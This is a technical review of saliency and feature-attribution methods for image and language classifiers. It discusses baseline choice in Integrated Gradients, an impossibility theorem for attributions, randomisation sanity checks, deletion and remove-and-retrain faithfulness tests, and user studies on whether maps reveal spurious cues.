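Let f(x₁, x₂) = x₁x₂ at the input (2, 3), where the output is 6. From the baseline (0, 0), the path is (2α, 3α), and the two derivatives along it are 3α and 2α. The attributions are 2 · ∫3α dα = 3 and 3 · ∫2α dα = 3. From the baseline (2, 0), x₁ never changes and gets 0, while x₂ gets 3 · ∫2 dα = 6. Both attributions are complete, and both baselines have an output of exactly zero, so Sundararajan and colleagues' advice to choose a baseline with an output near zero does not decide between them. The path also affects the attributions. Going from (0, 0) to (2, 0) and then to (2, 3) gives 0 to x₁ and 6 to x₂, because raising x₁ has no effect while x₂ is zero.

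The choice of baseline determines what an attribution explains. Higgs and colleagues describe a network that predicts the average global temperature from a map of annual temperatures. With a baseline of 0°C everywhere, the attributions were spread broadly over the tropics and subtropics. With the 1850–1880 average as the baseline, the attributions showed which regions made 2022 warmer than the pre-industrial period, and highlighted land and mid-latitude oceans. A climate scientist can choose the baseline that suits their question, but it is much less clear which baseline to use for a photograph of a dog.

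The usual choice is a black image, which Sundararajan and colleagues regard as the absence of any object. A black pixel then always gets zero, just as it does when one multiplies the gradient by the input. Sturmfels, Lundberg and Lee (2020), in *Visualizing the Impact of Feature Attribution Baselines*, show a correctly classified killer whale whose black parts the map does not highlight. They also give a medical version. If a patient's blood sugar is zero and the baseline is zero, blood sugar gets no credit for a prediction of high risk, even though such a level would be fatal. They discuss several alternatives, all of which have drawbacks of their own:

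| Baseline | Drawback |
|---|---|
| One constant colour | Pixels of that colour always get zero |
| For each pixel, the possible value farthest from its own | The baseline still contains much information about the photograph |
| A blurred copy of the photograph | Pixels similar to their neighbours get little credit |
| Random noise | Some pixels match the baseline by chance, unless one averages over many samples |
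| An average over many training photographs | The calculation needs more samples to converge |

Sturmfels and colleagues then deleted the highest-ranked pixels of 1,000 images and recorded how fast the logit fell. Random noise and training photographs did best as baselines, but the blurred baseline did equally well when the test deleted pixels by blurring them. The best baseline therefore depended partly on how the test replaced deleted pixels, and they do not recommend any one baseline.

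Another problem is that the images between the baseline and the input may be unlike any the network saw in training. They are darkened copies of the input if the baseline is black, and double exposures if it is another photograph. Sturmfels and colleagues found that the output for the correct class rises early on the path from black and then levels off, so most of the attribution comes from gradients at very dark copies. The network's response to these copies may not reflect how it treats ordinary photographs.

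### The constant-shift test

Kindermans, Hooker and colleagues (*The (Un)reliability of saliency methods*, 2017) tested whether a heatmap changes when nothing relevant to the prediction has changed. They used a network that classifies images of handwritten digits, with pixel values between 0 and 1, and subtracted 1 from every pixel. To compensate, they changed each first-layer bias b to b − w·m, where w holds the neuron's weights and m is the shift. Since w·(x + m) + b − w·m = w·x + b, each first-layer neuron receives the same total as before, so the predictions and gradients are identical.

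The problem can occur even with a single pixel. Let f(x) = 2x and x = 1, so the output and the product of gradient and input are both 2. After the shift, the pixel is 0 and the function is 2x + 2, so the output is still 2 but the product is 0.

In the experiment, vanilla gradients and guided backpropagation gave the same heatmaps for both networks, while multiplying the gradient by the input did not. Integrated Gradients failed with a baseline of all zeros, but passed when the baseline was the lowest pixel value in the data. Kindermans and colleagues then shifted the images by a checkerboard pattern instead of a constant value, and the checkerboard appeared in the heatmaps with both baselines. When they calculated the shift from a drawing of a cat, the cat was visible in heatmaps that were supposed to explain the classification of a digit.

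A zero baseline is a black image when pixels run from 0 to 1 and a white one when they run from −1 to 0, so the heatmap changed because the input was being compared with a different image. If the baseline moves together with the images, x − x′ stays the same and so does the attribution. *A Rigorous Study of Integrated Gradients Method and Extensions* lists a similar requirement, affine scale invariance, as an axiom: stretching and shifting both the input and the baseline, with the model adjusted to match, should leave the attributions unchanged. After the checkerboard shift, the counterpart of the black image is the checkerboard, and using it as the baseline would restore the original heatmap. A zero baseline can still mislead in practice, because someone who doesn't know how a network's inputs were prepared can't tell what image it represents.

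### Proposals from 2026

Sarpong and Commey (2026), in *Local Additive Feature Attribution*, argue that every attribution method makes assumptions. They trace disagreements between methods to five choices: what it means for a feature to be absent, the baseline, the path, which nearby inputs count as local, and which quantity the method passes back through the network. They propose a ten-item checklist so that papers state these choices alongside the heatmap. This would make attributions easier to compare, but it doesn't settle which baseline to use.

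In *The Neglected Baseline in Model Interpretation*, Cui and Fan (2026) defend the all-zero input as a baseline because people and networks both read an image from its pixel values, which start at zero. They acknowledge that an object detector still returns boxes and class scores for a black image, and treat those as the baseline for the output. They also want to judge methods by the gap between the attribution and the quantity it should account for. This criterion can expose a method that loses part of the output, but it doesn't determine which baseline to use, since the attributions (3, 3) and (0, 6) both account for x₁x₂ = 6 exactly.

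Kamalov, Thabtah and colleagues (2026), in *Path-Sampled Integrated Gradients*, average the attributions over many baselines spread along the straight line. They prove that for evenly spread baselines this amounts to a single integral in which the gradient at α has weight α:

(x_i − x′_i) · ∫₀¹ α · ∂f/∂x_i(γ(α)) dα

If the gradients along the path contain independent random noise, the weights reduce the variance of the attribution to one third. But they also shrink the attribution itself, which for a linear function falls to half. The standard deviation of the noise falls only to about 58%, so the noise grows relative to the attribution. The saturated function at x = 2 gets an attribution of 0.25 instead of 1, because the weights are lowest near the baseline, where the function rises. The method also does not satisfy completeness in its usual form. Kamalov and colleagues tested it on three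 simple functions with artificial noise, which is little evidence about trained networks.

Others change the path instead. On the straight line, all pixels move towards their final values together. *Guided Integrated Gradients* (Kapishnikov, Venugopalan and colleagues, 2021) changes the pixels with the smallest gradients first, and its maps have less noise outside the object. *Spectral Integrated Gradients for Coarse-to-Fine Feature Attribution* (2026) proposes a path that adds coarse structure before fine detail. It also lists paths that run from a blurred image to a sharp one, through the steps of a diffusion model, or through a generator's latent space. The last two are meant to keep the intermediate images realistic. But in the comparison in *FRInGe* (2026), the latent path ended at a VAE's reconstruction of the input, which was not quite the image whose prediction was being explained.

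In language models, the features are words or parts of words. In *Hessian-Enhanced Token Attribution (HETA)*, Pramanik, Bastian and colleagues (2026) add second derivatives because they consider gradients along a path insufficient. To test attribution methods, they built 2,000 paragraphs, each combining an irrelevant piece of a story with a science passage that answers a question. A positive score means that a method gives more credit to the words marked as evidence than to the story. Integrated Gradients scored between −0.28 and −0.41 on four models, and HETA scored between 4.25 and 5.10. These numbers are hard to interpret, because Pramanik and colleagues describe the attributions as non-negative and summing to one, and such attributions could not score above 1. The test also measures whether a method credits the words that contain the evidence, which may not be the words the model used.

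### An impossibility theorem

People often want an attribution to tell them how the output would change if a feature were slightly higher or lower. A loan applicant may want to know whether to raise or reduce some amount, and a radiologist may want to know whether a watermark on an X-ray affects the diagnosis. *Impossibility Theorems for Feature Attribution* (Bilodeau, Jaques and colleagues, 2022) proves that, under four conditions, an attribution need not help answer such questions at all.

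- Completeness: the attributions add up to the output at the input minus the output at the baseline, or minus its average if there are many baselines.
- Linearity: if the function is a sum of separate functions of single features, f₁(x₁) + ... + f_n(x_n), the attribution of feature j is the one the method would give for f_j alone. This differs from the linearity axiom above, which concerns weighted sums of networks.
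- A rich model class: the predictor could be any function that behaves in some chosen way in an interval around x_j and consists of a few linear pieces elsewhere. Moderately large ReLU networks can represent such functions if the chosen behaviour is itself piecewise linear.
- A baseline away from the input: at least some of the baseline values of feature j lie outside the interval.

Integrated Gradients and SHAP are both complete and linear in this sense. The proof for a single baseline uses a function that depends only on feature j. Any complete and linear method must give that feature the attribution f_j(x_j) − f_j(x′_j). For any behaviour inside the interval and any number φ, the model class contains a function that behaves that way inside the interval and then bends so that its value at the baseline, which lies outside the interval, is f_j(x_j) − φ. The attribution of this function is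 φ, so every attribution is compatible with every local behaviour.

For example, let f(x) = 4x − 3x², with x = 1 and a baseline of 0. The output is 1 at the input and 0 at the baseline, so the attribution to x is +1. But the slope at x = 1 is 4 − 6 = −2, and raising x to 1.1 lowers the output from 1 to 0.77. The function g(x) = x gives the same attribution for the same input and baseline, but raising x raises its output.

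The theorem applies to any rule that uses only the attribution to decide between two local behaviours, such as rising and falling. The rule's guaranteed rate of correct detections cannot exceed its worst-case rate of false alarms, so it guarantees no better performance than a coin toss. The axioms are still consistent, since Integrated Gradients satisfies them, although Sarpong and Commey's summary of the theorem suggests that they contradict each other. The attribution of +1 correctly accounts for the difference between f(1) and f(0), but it is a mistake to treat that difference as a prediction of how f behaves near x = 1.

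### Experiments, limits and replies

The theorem is a worst-case result. For any given rule, some pair of functions defeats it, but networks trained on real data might behave better. Bilodeau and colleagues offer two kinds of evidence that the problem is not confined to contrived functions. First, they prove that for the simple family axⁿ − x, with a drawn from a standard Gaussian, the attribution and the slope at x = 1 have opposite signs between 25% and 50% of the time for a certain range of baselines.

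They also ran experiments on five tabular datasets (wine, credit, chess, *E. coli* proteins and abalone) and three image datasets (MNIST, Fashion-MNIST and CIFAR-10). For each dataset, they trained ten networks and explained 20 test examples per network. Accuracy ranged from 80% to 100%, except on abalone, where the networks predicted a number rather than a class. To get correct answers to test the attributions against, they moved one feature at a time through 20 values, up to 10% of its range in either direction, and recorded the output. They then checked whether raising or lowering the feature gave the higher output on average, and whether the output varied unusually strongly. For each method, they tried 40 thresholds on the attribution and plotted correct detections against false alarms.

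The curves for SHAP and Integrated Gradients were close to random guessing in almost all cases. On some of the tables, the plain gradient, SmoothGrad and LIME, which fits a linear model to the outputs at nearby inputs, did much better. On the images, every method was close to guessing, including the plain gradient, so the image results don't show that completeness caused the poor performance. Each image feature was a single pixel, and knowing the slope for one pixel may be of little use over a tenth of its range. The networks were small, so the experiments don't show how the methods would perform on a large ImageNet classifier.

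The theorem does not apply to linear models because they are not rich enough. Their attribution is w_j(x_j − x′_j), and dividing it by x_j − x′_j gives the slope w_j. For other functions, the same division applied to Integrated Gradients gives only the average slope along the path. For 4x − 3x², the average slope between x = 0 and x = 1 is 1, although the slope falls from 4 to −2.

The plain gradient avoids this problem because it doesn't use a baseline. Bilodeau and colleagues prove that, for sufficiently small changes, the gradient always distinguishes a feature that matters from one that doesn't, while complete and linear methods still can't. In the example, the gradient is −2, which is correct. But how small the change must be depends on the function, and the gradient doesn't show when a change is too large.

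For a larger change, the reliable course is to make it and look at the output. Bilodeau and colleagues calculate how many random trials one needs to find out whether a feature affects the output, provided that the slope never exceeds a known limit L. If the feature can move by up to δ and only a change in output of at least ε matters, n trials never raise a false alarm and detect a real effect with probability

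1 − (1 − 2ε/(Lδ))ⁿ

With L = 1, δ = 0.05 and ε = 0.01, five trials detect an effect 92% of the time. If ten pixels of a watermark can all vary independently, detecting an effect more than 90% of the time takes roughly 20,000 trials, and this number grows exponentially with the number of pixels. Varying the brightness of the whole watermark at once turns it back into a single feature, but this tests only that one kind of change.

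## Faithfulness: testing whether a map reflects the network

There is no known correct answer to compare a saliency map with. Hooker, Erhan and colleagues (2018) point out in *A Benchmark for Interpretability Methods in Deep Neural Networks* that anyone who already knew which parts of the input mattered to the network would not need the map. Whether a map helps its users is a separate question that requires experiments with them.

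Researchers therefore test faithfulness indirectly. They either change the network and check whether the map changes, or remove the parts of the image that the map highlights and check whether the network's output changes. Both kinds of test are better at detecting an unfaithful map than at confirming that a map is faithful.

### Randomising the network

If a map explains what a network has learned, destroying what it has learned should change the map. Adebayo, Gilmer and colleagues (2018) proposed two tests of this in *Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps*. In the first, weight randomisation, they replaced the trained weights with random numbers, starting at the layer that computes the logits and working down towards the pixels, and computed a new map at each stage. They also randomised each layer on its own. In the second, label randomisation, they shuffled the training labels, so that a picture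 of a 3 might be labelled 7, and trained a new network until it got more than 95% of the shuffled labels right. Such a network has memorised its training images and can only guess on new ones.

They randomised Inception v3, an ImageNet classifier, in 17 stages, and also used small networks trained on handwritten digits and on pictures of clothing. They compared maps with four measures: the rank correlation of the pixel scores with their signs kept; the same correlation for absolute values; the structural similarity index (SSIM), which compares patterns within small windows; and a correlation between the directions of edges. When they compared the gradient maps of 50 images with random noise, all four measures averaged within 0.002 of zero, so a clearly positive value means that some of the original map has survived.

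Plain gradients and Grad-CAM passed because their maps changed substantially in both tests. Guided backpropagation and Guided Grad-CAM failed. For example, Adebayo and colleagues show guided backpropagation maps of a child's X-ray for a network that estimates bone age. The map made with the trained weights is practically indistinguishable from the one made with random weights. Grad-CAM's result is less clear than a simple pass, because on Inception v3 its SSIM values were as high as those of the two methods that failed.

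The original result for guided backpropagation was also somewhat exaggerated. Sixt, Granz and Landgraf (2019), in *When Explanations Lie*, confirmed that a bug in the code had kept the maps identical even when the early layers were random. In their own runs on VGG-16, the maps still didn't change when they randomised the last layer, which decides between the classes.

For Integrated Gradients and the product of gradient and input, the correlation between signed scores fell to zero almost as soon as the top layers were randomised, but the outline of the bird in the photograph remained visible through many further stages. The outline comes from multiplying by the input. Take an image with four pixels, (0, 0, 1, 1), and two unrelated random gradients, (0.3, −0.8, 0.5, −0.2) and (−0.6, 0.1, −0.4, 0.7). The products are (0, 0, 0.5, −0.2) and (0, 0, −0.4, 0.7). Their signs disagree, but both maps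 are zero on the left and nonzero on the right, like the image.

Kokhlikyan, Miglani and colleagues (2021), in *Investigating Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps with Image and Text Classification*, measured this effect by leaving out the factor x − x′ from Integrated Gradients. Without it, the SSIM between the original and randomised maps fell to about half, and the maps looked random from the third stage on. In a language model that classifies film reviews, the maps changed with the weights with or without the factor. That model represents each word as a long list of numbers, and the method adds up the scores for those numbers, so any pattern inherited from the input largely cancels out.

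### Why guided backpropagation redraws the image

*A Theoretical Explanation for Perplexing Behaviors of Backpropagation-based Visualizations* (Nie, Zhang and Patel, 2018) explains where the guided backpropagation pictures come from. It starts with a network whose weights are all random. The network has one convolutional layer with many filters, a ReLU, and a final layer that computes the logits. A filter w fires on an image patch y if w·y is positive. For each patch, backpropagation multiplies each filter that fired by its weight in the final layer and adds up the results.

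Suppose a patch has two pixels, y = (1, 0), and the filters (1, 1) and (1, −1) fire on it. Each fires because it points partly towards the patch, but the parts perpendicular to the patch are opposite. If both filters have a weight of 1, the perpendicular parts cancel and the sum is (2, 0), a brighter copy of the patch. If the weights are 1 and −1, the parts pointing towards the patch cancel instead, and the sum is (0, 2), which doesn't resemble the patch.

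Random weights are negative as often as positive, so the true gradient comes out as noise. Guided backpropagation discards the filters with negative weights and sums the rest. When enough filters remain, their components perpendicular to the image patch cancel, so the sum approximates the patch. This happens all over the image, so the result is a copy of the image, whichever logit one starts from.

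Small filters make this possible, because larger patches need more filters to cancel the sideways parts. For filters of 3 by 3 pixels with three colours, Nie and colleagues estimate that about a thousand are enough to keep the error below 0.1. In a fully connected network, where every neuron sees the whole image, even 70,000 random neurons gave a worse picture than 64 filters did in a convolutional network. Deconvolution behaves in much the same way if the network has max-pooling, but gives noise if it doesn't.

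A trained network reproduces only part of the image. Its early filters respond to edges and similar patterns, so smooth patches barely activate them and are missing from the result. Which parts remain hardly depends on the class, even though the result looks like a deliberate selection of the important ones. In VGG-16, Nie and colleagues found that signals from different neurons in the first fully connected layer produce almost the same picture when they reach the pixels.

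Nie and colleagues then altered a photograph of a panda imperceptibly so that VGG-16 classified it as a busby, a fur hat. The gradient map changed a lot, but the guided backpropagation picture still showed the panda. That picture also barely changed when they kept the trained convolutional layers and randomised everything after them. This explains why Selvaraju and colleagues obtained nearly identical "tiger cat" and "boxer" pictures from one photograph.

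Sixt and colleagues found a different fault in methods that pass back only positive contributions, such as deep Taylor decomposition, excitation backpropagation and one common form of layer-wise relevance propagation. Each layer multiplies the signal by a matrix with no negative entries, and a long product of such matrices gives nearly the same result for any starting signal. Suppose every layer has two neurons, and each passes 70% of its signal to the neuron directly below and 30% to the other. A signal that starts as (1, 0) becomes (0.7, 0.3), then (0.58, 0.42), and after five layers about (0.505, 0.495). A signal that starts as (0, 1) ends as about (0.495, 0.505), so the result hardly depends on the last layer's decision.

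The effect is just as clear in VGG-16. When Sixt and colleagues compared the map for the correct class with the map for a random class, the SSIM was very close to 1 for the methods with this fault and between 0.4 and 0.8 for the others. Ordinary gradients don't have the fault because their matrices contain negative entries. DeepLIFT avoids it by letting positive and negative contributions influence each other during the backward pass. The theorem about matrix products doesn't cover guided backpropagation, whose extra ReLU makes the backward pass nonlinear. *Unifying Perplexing Behaviors in Modified BP Attributions through Alignment Perspective* (2025) offers a theory that makes weaker assumptions and also covers guided backpropagation.

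### Replies to the randomisation tests

A map can also stay the same when a trained network is replaced by a random one because both networks depend on the same part of the image. Yona and Greenfeld (2021), in *Revisiting Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps*, note that a picture of a handwritten digit contains only the digit, so a faithful map of almost any network, trained or not, would highlight it. They designed tasks in which a trained network has to ignore part of the image. In one, the network decides whether the bottom half of a digit is missing. In another, each image shows two objects side by side, such as an espresso and a baboon, and only one determines the label. On these tasks, guided backpropagation gave clearly different maps for trained and random networks and highlighted the relevant object, just as the plain gradient did.

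This shows that guided backpropagation depends on the weights, which the analysis by Nie and colleagues also implies, since the trained filters determine which patches appear. It doesn't show that the method reflects the final layers, because Yona and Greenfeld compared whole networks, and a network trained to ignore the baboon can filter it out in its early layers. An ordinary classifier that recognises both cats and dogs has to keep information about both in its early layers. The evidence also consists of only a few example pictures.

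The outcome also depends on the network. Padmanabhan, Plöger and colleagues (2023), in *Sanity Checks for Saliency Methods Explaining Object Detectors*, scored four methods on three object detectors by inspecting 15 detections. All four methods shared the top score of 7 on EfficientDet-D0, but guided backpropagation scored only 1 on Faster R-CNN. EfficientDet-D0 has no ReLUs, so guided backpropagation has no signals to discard there and is the same as the gradient. On Faster R-CNN, the randomised maps contained a checkerboard pattern that raised the SSIM, even though the pattern shifted across the image.

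Binder, Weber and colleagues (2022), in *Shortcomings of Top-Down Randomization-Based Sanity Checks*, object to ranking methods by how much their maps change. A method that returned new random noise each time would get the best possible score, because two unrelated noise patterns have an SSIM near zero. Gradients of deep ReLU networks are rather noisy, so part of their good score may come from this noise.

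Binder and colleagues also argue that even a faithful map should change only to a limited extent when layers are randomised from the top down. The lower layers stay intact at first, and if they do not respond to the surface of a lake, randomising the layers above cannot make the lake affect the output. Strong activations also tend to stay influential. Suppose a neuron with random weights receives equal numbers of strong and weak activations, and the strong ones are ten times as large. Binder and colleagues prove that the weak ones have only about a 3% chance of outweighing a positive contribution from the strong ones. In networks with skip connections, which carry a signal past a layer unchanged, randomising that layer may hardly alter the output. In a ResNet-34, they found that the logits before and after such a change were still clearly correlated.

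In their own comparison, guided backpropagation did better than the gradient, gradient times input and Integrated Gradients. They blurred the 30 highest-scoring regions in each of 1,000 ImageNet photographs and measured how far the network's confidence fell. This result supports guided backpropagation less than it appears to, because blurring does the most damage to edges and textures, which are what guided backpropagation highlights. The method could therefore do well on this test without reflecting how the network chose the class.

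Binder and colleagues conclude that randomisation should be used as a pass-or-fail test, not to rank methods. If randomising some layers changes the output but not the map, the map cannot explain what those layers contributed. Passing shows only that the map depends on the weights in some way. For example, a method that computed the gradient and then rearranged the pixel scores, using the same rearrangement for every image, would pass as easily as the gradient does, but its maps would be useless.

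Randomisation is still useful as a pass-or-fail test, because some methods in use fail it. Shahbodaghkhan and colleagues found in 2026 that maps from Eigen-CAM and LayerCAM, two relatives of Grad-CAM, had correlations of 1.000 and 0.920 with the originals even after randomisation had left the network unable to classify anything.

### Deletion and insertion

The other kind of test alters the image and leaves the network unchanged. Deletion, which Poolpol and colleagues used in the comparison of transformer maps above, removes the highest-scoring patches first and measures the area under the network's confidence curve. Insertion starts with an empty image and adds the patches in the same order. A faithful map should give a small area for deletion and a large one for insertion.

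Suppose a photograph consists of five patches: the dog's muzzle, ears and coat, the book, and the floor. The network's confidence in "greyhound" is 0.9. Removing the muzzle lowers it by 0.4, removing either the ears or the coat lowers it by 0.2, and removing the book or the floor has no effect. Map A ranks the patches in the order muzzle, ears, coat, book, floor. Map B ranks them in the order book, muzzle, floor, ears, coat.

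| Patches removed or added | 0 | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 | Area |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Map A, deletion | 0.9 | 0.5 | 0.3 | 0.1 | 0.1 | 0.1 | 0.30 |
| Map B, deletion | 0.9 | 0.9 | 0.5 | 0.5 | 0.3 | 0.1 | 0.54 |
| Map A, insertion | 0.1 | 0.5 | 0.7 | 0.9 | 0.9 | 0.9 | 0.70 |
| Map B, insertion | 0.1 | 0.1 | 0.5 | 0.5 | 0.7 | 0.9 | 0.46 |

Each step covers a fifth of the width, and its height is the average of the confidence before and after it. Map A does better on both tests. The two areas for each map add up to 1, so the insertion score adds no information to the deletion score. This happens only because the effects of the patches are additive. If the confidence were instead 0.9 whenever the muzzle or the ears were visible, and 0.1 otherwise, map A would get 0.34 for deletion, and a map that ranks the coat between the muzzle and the ears would get 0.50. Both would get 0.82 for insertion,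 because the muzzle alone restores the full confidence.

One of many variants, used in *What Pixels Are Enough?* (2026), removes the least relevant pixels first, so a large area under the curve is good. Applied papers now often report such tests alongside weight randomisation. *Toward Deployable Bangla Sign Language Recognition* (Ahmed and Syfullah, 2026) uses both to check Grad-CAM maps that highlight the signing hand.

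### Retraining after removal

In the example, a removed patch stopped contributing. In a real image, something has to replace the patch, usually a flat colour, and the network may never have been trained on photographs with blocks of flat colour in them. Its confidence may then fall because the image is unfamiliar, even if the missing patch didn't matter.

Hooker and colleagues measured the size of this effect by replacing a random 90% of the pixels in ImageNet photographs with the average colour. A ResNet-50 trained on ordinary photographs classified 76.68% of intact images correctly, but only 0.5% of the altered ones. A new ResNet-50 trained on altered images reached 63.53% accuracy on them. Most of the information needed for classification was therefore still there, and the first network failed mainly because the images were unfamiliar.

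Their test, ROAR (remove and retrain), therefore trains a new network after the removal:

1. Compute a map for every training and test image.
2. Replace the highest-scoring 10%, 30%, 50%, 70% or 90% of the pixels with the average colour.
3. Train a new network from scratch on the altered training images and measure its accuracy on the altered test images.

In ROAR, lower accuracy indicates a better map. Hooker and colleagues first tried the method on artificial data with 16 features, only four of which carried information. They used the worst possible ranking, with the useless features on top. Without retraining, removing the top features quickly lowered the accuracy, which made the ranking look good. With retraining, the accuracy held until all 12 useless features, 75% of the total, had been removed.

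They then tested 18 ways of scoring pixels on ImageNet and on collections of bird and food photographs, and trained five networks for each condition. Gradients, Integrated Gradients and guided backpropagation did no better than choosing pixels at random. SmoothGrad did worse than the single maps it averages. Only two variants of SmoothGrad clearly beat random choice. One squares the noisy maps before averaging them, and the other, VarGrad, takes their variance.

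*Fine-Grained Neural Network Explanation by Identifying Input Features with Predictive Information* (2021) reports a similar result on CIFAR-10, a collection of tiny photographs. Removing the 70% of pixels ranked highest by Integrated Gradients or guided backpropagation did not lower accuracy after retraining, whereas removing those ranked highest by Grad-CAM did.

These results don't prove that the gradient-based maps are unfaithful, because the retrained network is not the one that the map explains. If the original network recognised greyhounds by the muzzle, a map that highlights the muzzle is faithful. But a network retrained on images with the muzzles removed can learn to use the ears instead, and its accuracy will hardly fall. Hooker and colleagues acknowledge this problem with redundant features. They remove several different fractions of the pixels because they expect accuracy to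 drop sharply once all the redundant features are gone.

ROAR also favours maps that remove pixels in large blocks. Song, Cha and Seo (2023), in *On Pitfalls of RemOve-And-Retrain*, compared two ways of removing half of each bird photograph, neither of which used a network to choose the pixels. Accuracy after retraining was 71% when scattered random pixels were removed and 28% when one random rectangle was removed. A network can estimate a missing pixel from its neighbours, but it can't do the same for a large missing region, such as the bird's head.

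Song and colleagues then blurred the maps of several methods before running ROAR. Blurring cannot add information about the network, because it uses only the map. Yet it lowered the retrained accuracy in 76 of 81 comparisons, which counts as an improvement. Grad-CAM's success on CIFAR-10 may therefore be partly due to the smoothness of its maps. The same 2021 paper raised this possibility and found that smoothing its own maps made them score as well as Grad-CAM's.

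Another objection is that the holes can reveal the class. If a method removed the left half of every cat picture and the right half of every dog picture, a retrained network could reach 100% accuracy from the position of the gap, even if the removed halves contained everything that the original network used. Less extreme cases are easy to find. A map that traces a dog precisely leaves a dog-shaped grey hole, and ROAR would give that map a poor score because the retrained network could recognise the dog from its outline.

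ROAD (remove and debias), which Rong and colleagues introduced in 2022, fills each missing pixel with a weighted average of its neighbours and a little noise, to make the holes hard to see. The filled image is also closer to the images the original network was trained on, so the test doesn't need retraining, which saves a great deal of computing. But ROAD doesn't remove the preference for blocks. When Song and colleagues repeated their experiment with it, blurring improved the score in 78 of 81 comparisons.

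### Replacement values in a breast MRI study

How much the replacement matters is clear from the breast MRI study by Poolpol and colleagues (September 2026). Their comparison of seven methods, described above, used attention masking, which leaves a patch out of the transformer's computation, so that nothing has to take its place. They also tried three ways of filling the patch: with "black" or "white" values far outside the range of the scans, or with the lowest intensity in the scan. The areas under the deletion curves for the class-specific methods were:

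| Map | Black | Lowest intensity | White | Attention masking |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Random order | 0.355 | 0.476 | 0.409 | 0.512 |
| Grad-CAM | 0.347 | 0.323 | 0.332 | 0.336 |
| Gradient attention rollout | 0.346 | 0.327 | 0.342 | 0.336 |
| Grad-SAM | 0.352 | 0.377 | 0.373 | 0.412 |
| GMAR | 0.355 | 0.376 | 0.369 | 0.412 |
| HiResCAM | 0.358 | 0.388 | 0.383 | 0.417 |

With black patches, the methods score between 0.346 and 0.358 and a random order scores 0.355, so this test alone would suggest that the maps contain no information. With attention masking, the same maps score between 0.336 and 0.417, well below the 0.512 for a random order. Black patches probably hide this difference because their extreme values disrupt the network wherever they appear, so its confidence drops sharply whichever patches are replaced first.

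How a method compares with a random order also depends on the test. Grad-SAM is clearly better than random at deletion with attention masking, but at insertion it scores 0.525 against 0.505 for a random order, which is well within the margin of error. GMAR is also close to random at insertion, and its deletion result is uncertain because Poolpol and colleagues give its area under attention masking as 0.412 in one table and about 0.446 in another. Grad-CAM and gradient attention rollout are the two best methods in every column, but their scores are too close to rank one above the other.

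When versions of a test give such different results, researchers may be tempted to trust the one that favours their own method. Shahbodaghkhan and colleagues' method did worse than some rivals at deletion on brain scans but not on ordinary photographs. They attribute this to the test, because replacing brain tissue produces very unrealistic images. The breast MRI results make this explanation plausible, but they don't show that the method would outperform its rivals on a fairer test. Shahbodaghkhan and colleagues also recommend a coarser version of their map when deletion is the measure that matters, as one would expect if removal tests give large blocks better scores.

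Convolutional networks cannot use attention masking because their filters need a value at every pixel. The closest equivalent is to fill the removed region with realistic content, and some later methods do this with a generative model.

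## Usefulness: whether saliency maps help people judge a model

A saliency map is useful if people make better decisions with it than without it. How useful it is depends on the decision. A map that helps an engineer find out whether a network relies on the wrong cue may not help a doctor decide whether to believe a particular diagnosis.

Usefulness is separate from faithfulness. Suppose a network always tells dog breeds apart by the muzzle. A faithful map will highlight the muzzle whether the answer is right or wrong, so it can't help anyone spot the errors. An unfaithful map can do harm by being persuasive, like the heatmap over the lesion in the pneumonia example. Removal and randomisation tests don't measure usefulness because they don't involve people making decisions.

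### Planted cues

Researchers can test whether saliency maps expose a wrong cue by planting one in the training data. Adebayo, Muelly and colleagues (2022) did this in *Post hoc Explanations may be Ineffective for Detecting Unknown Spurious Correlation*, using hand X-rays sorted into five stages of bone age, knee X-rays sorted by severity of arthritis, and photographs of ten dog breeds. They added a hospital tag, a pattern of vertical stripes or a blurred background to the training images of a single class. For instance, the hand X-rays in the pre-puberty class carried the tag "MGH".

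To check that a network had learned the cue, the researchers added the cue to images that the network had assigned to other classes. They called the network spurious if more than 85% of the predictions switched to the cue's class. A network counted as normal only if fewer than 10% switched, for any cue and any class.

They then made maps with four methods and compared them using SSIM, on which identical images score 1. The ideal map for a spurious network marks the cue and nothing else. These are the results for bone age:

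| Comparison | Gradient | SmoothGrad | Integrated Gradients | Guided backpropagation |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Spurious network's map and the ideal map (tag) | 0.65 | 0.66 | 0.67 | 0.81 |
| Normal network's map and the same ideal map (tag) | 0.56 | 0.53 | 0.46 | 0.61 |
| Both networks' maps of images without the tag | 0.37 | 0.39 | 0.35 | 0.75 |
| Spurious network's map and the ideal map (blur) | 0.21 | 0.20 | 0.19 | 0.13 |

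The spurious network's maps mark the tag, but the maps of the normal network, which doesn't use the tag, mark it almost as strongly. On the dog photographs, the plain gradient matched the ideal map better for the normal network (0.76) than for the spurious one (0.71). A bright tag is therefore a reason to investigate, but it doesn't establish that the network uses the tag. Guided backpropagation scored highest both for finding the tag and for marking it wrongly, as one would expect of a method that partly copies the edges in an image.

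None of the methods found the blurred background. This result is less certain than the others, because another table in the paper gives values of 0.49 to 0.92 for what appears to be the same comparison.

### Suspected and unknown cues

An engineer who doesn't know about the tag may look only at images without it. Adebayo and colleagues conclude that the maps would then give no warning, because those of the spurious and normal networks are too similar. The third row of the table clearly supports this only for guided backpropagation. For the other methods, the similarity is weak by the authors' own scale. But a difference between maps need not point to a fault, since the study of electrocardiograms found that maps can differ a good deal between networks that differ only in their random seed. The engineer also has no second network for comparison. *Explainer Divergence Scores (EDS)* (2022) proposes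 another measure and argues that some explanations may be effective for unknown cues, but a person might never notice a difference that a measure can detect.

Adebayo and colleagues therefore ran an experiment with 200 people, about half of whom had trained a machine-learning model. Participants rated, from 1 (definitely not) to 5 (definitely), whether they would recommend a dog-breed classifier for use. Some had been warned that the classifier might rely on a spurious cue. When participants saw only the predictions, the median rating for networks that relied on a spurious cue was 4, with or without the warning. With SmoothGrad maps it was 3 in both groups, but the effect was statistically significant only among those who had not been warned. The maps therefore made people somewhat more doubtful, but not enough to reject the network. The median fell below 3 only among people who had been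 warned and who saw the results of TCAV, a method that measures how strongly a class score responds to a concept the user supplies, such as the tag.

Maps have nevertheless exposed real shortcuts. Earlier examples were the metal token on chest X-rays and the hairstyles in the doctor-and-nurse classifier. *Explainability Requires Interactivity* (Kirchler, Graf and colleagues, 2021) mentions another, a network that recognised horses by copyright notices in the photographs. These cues are all visible and appear in a different part of the image from what the network is supposed to use. Adebayo and colleagues add that the user has to look at an image that contains the cue and compute the map for the class associated with it. Someone who already suspects the cue can do both, and then test the suspicion by removing the cue from the image.

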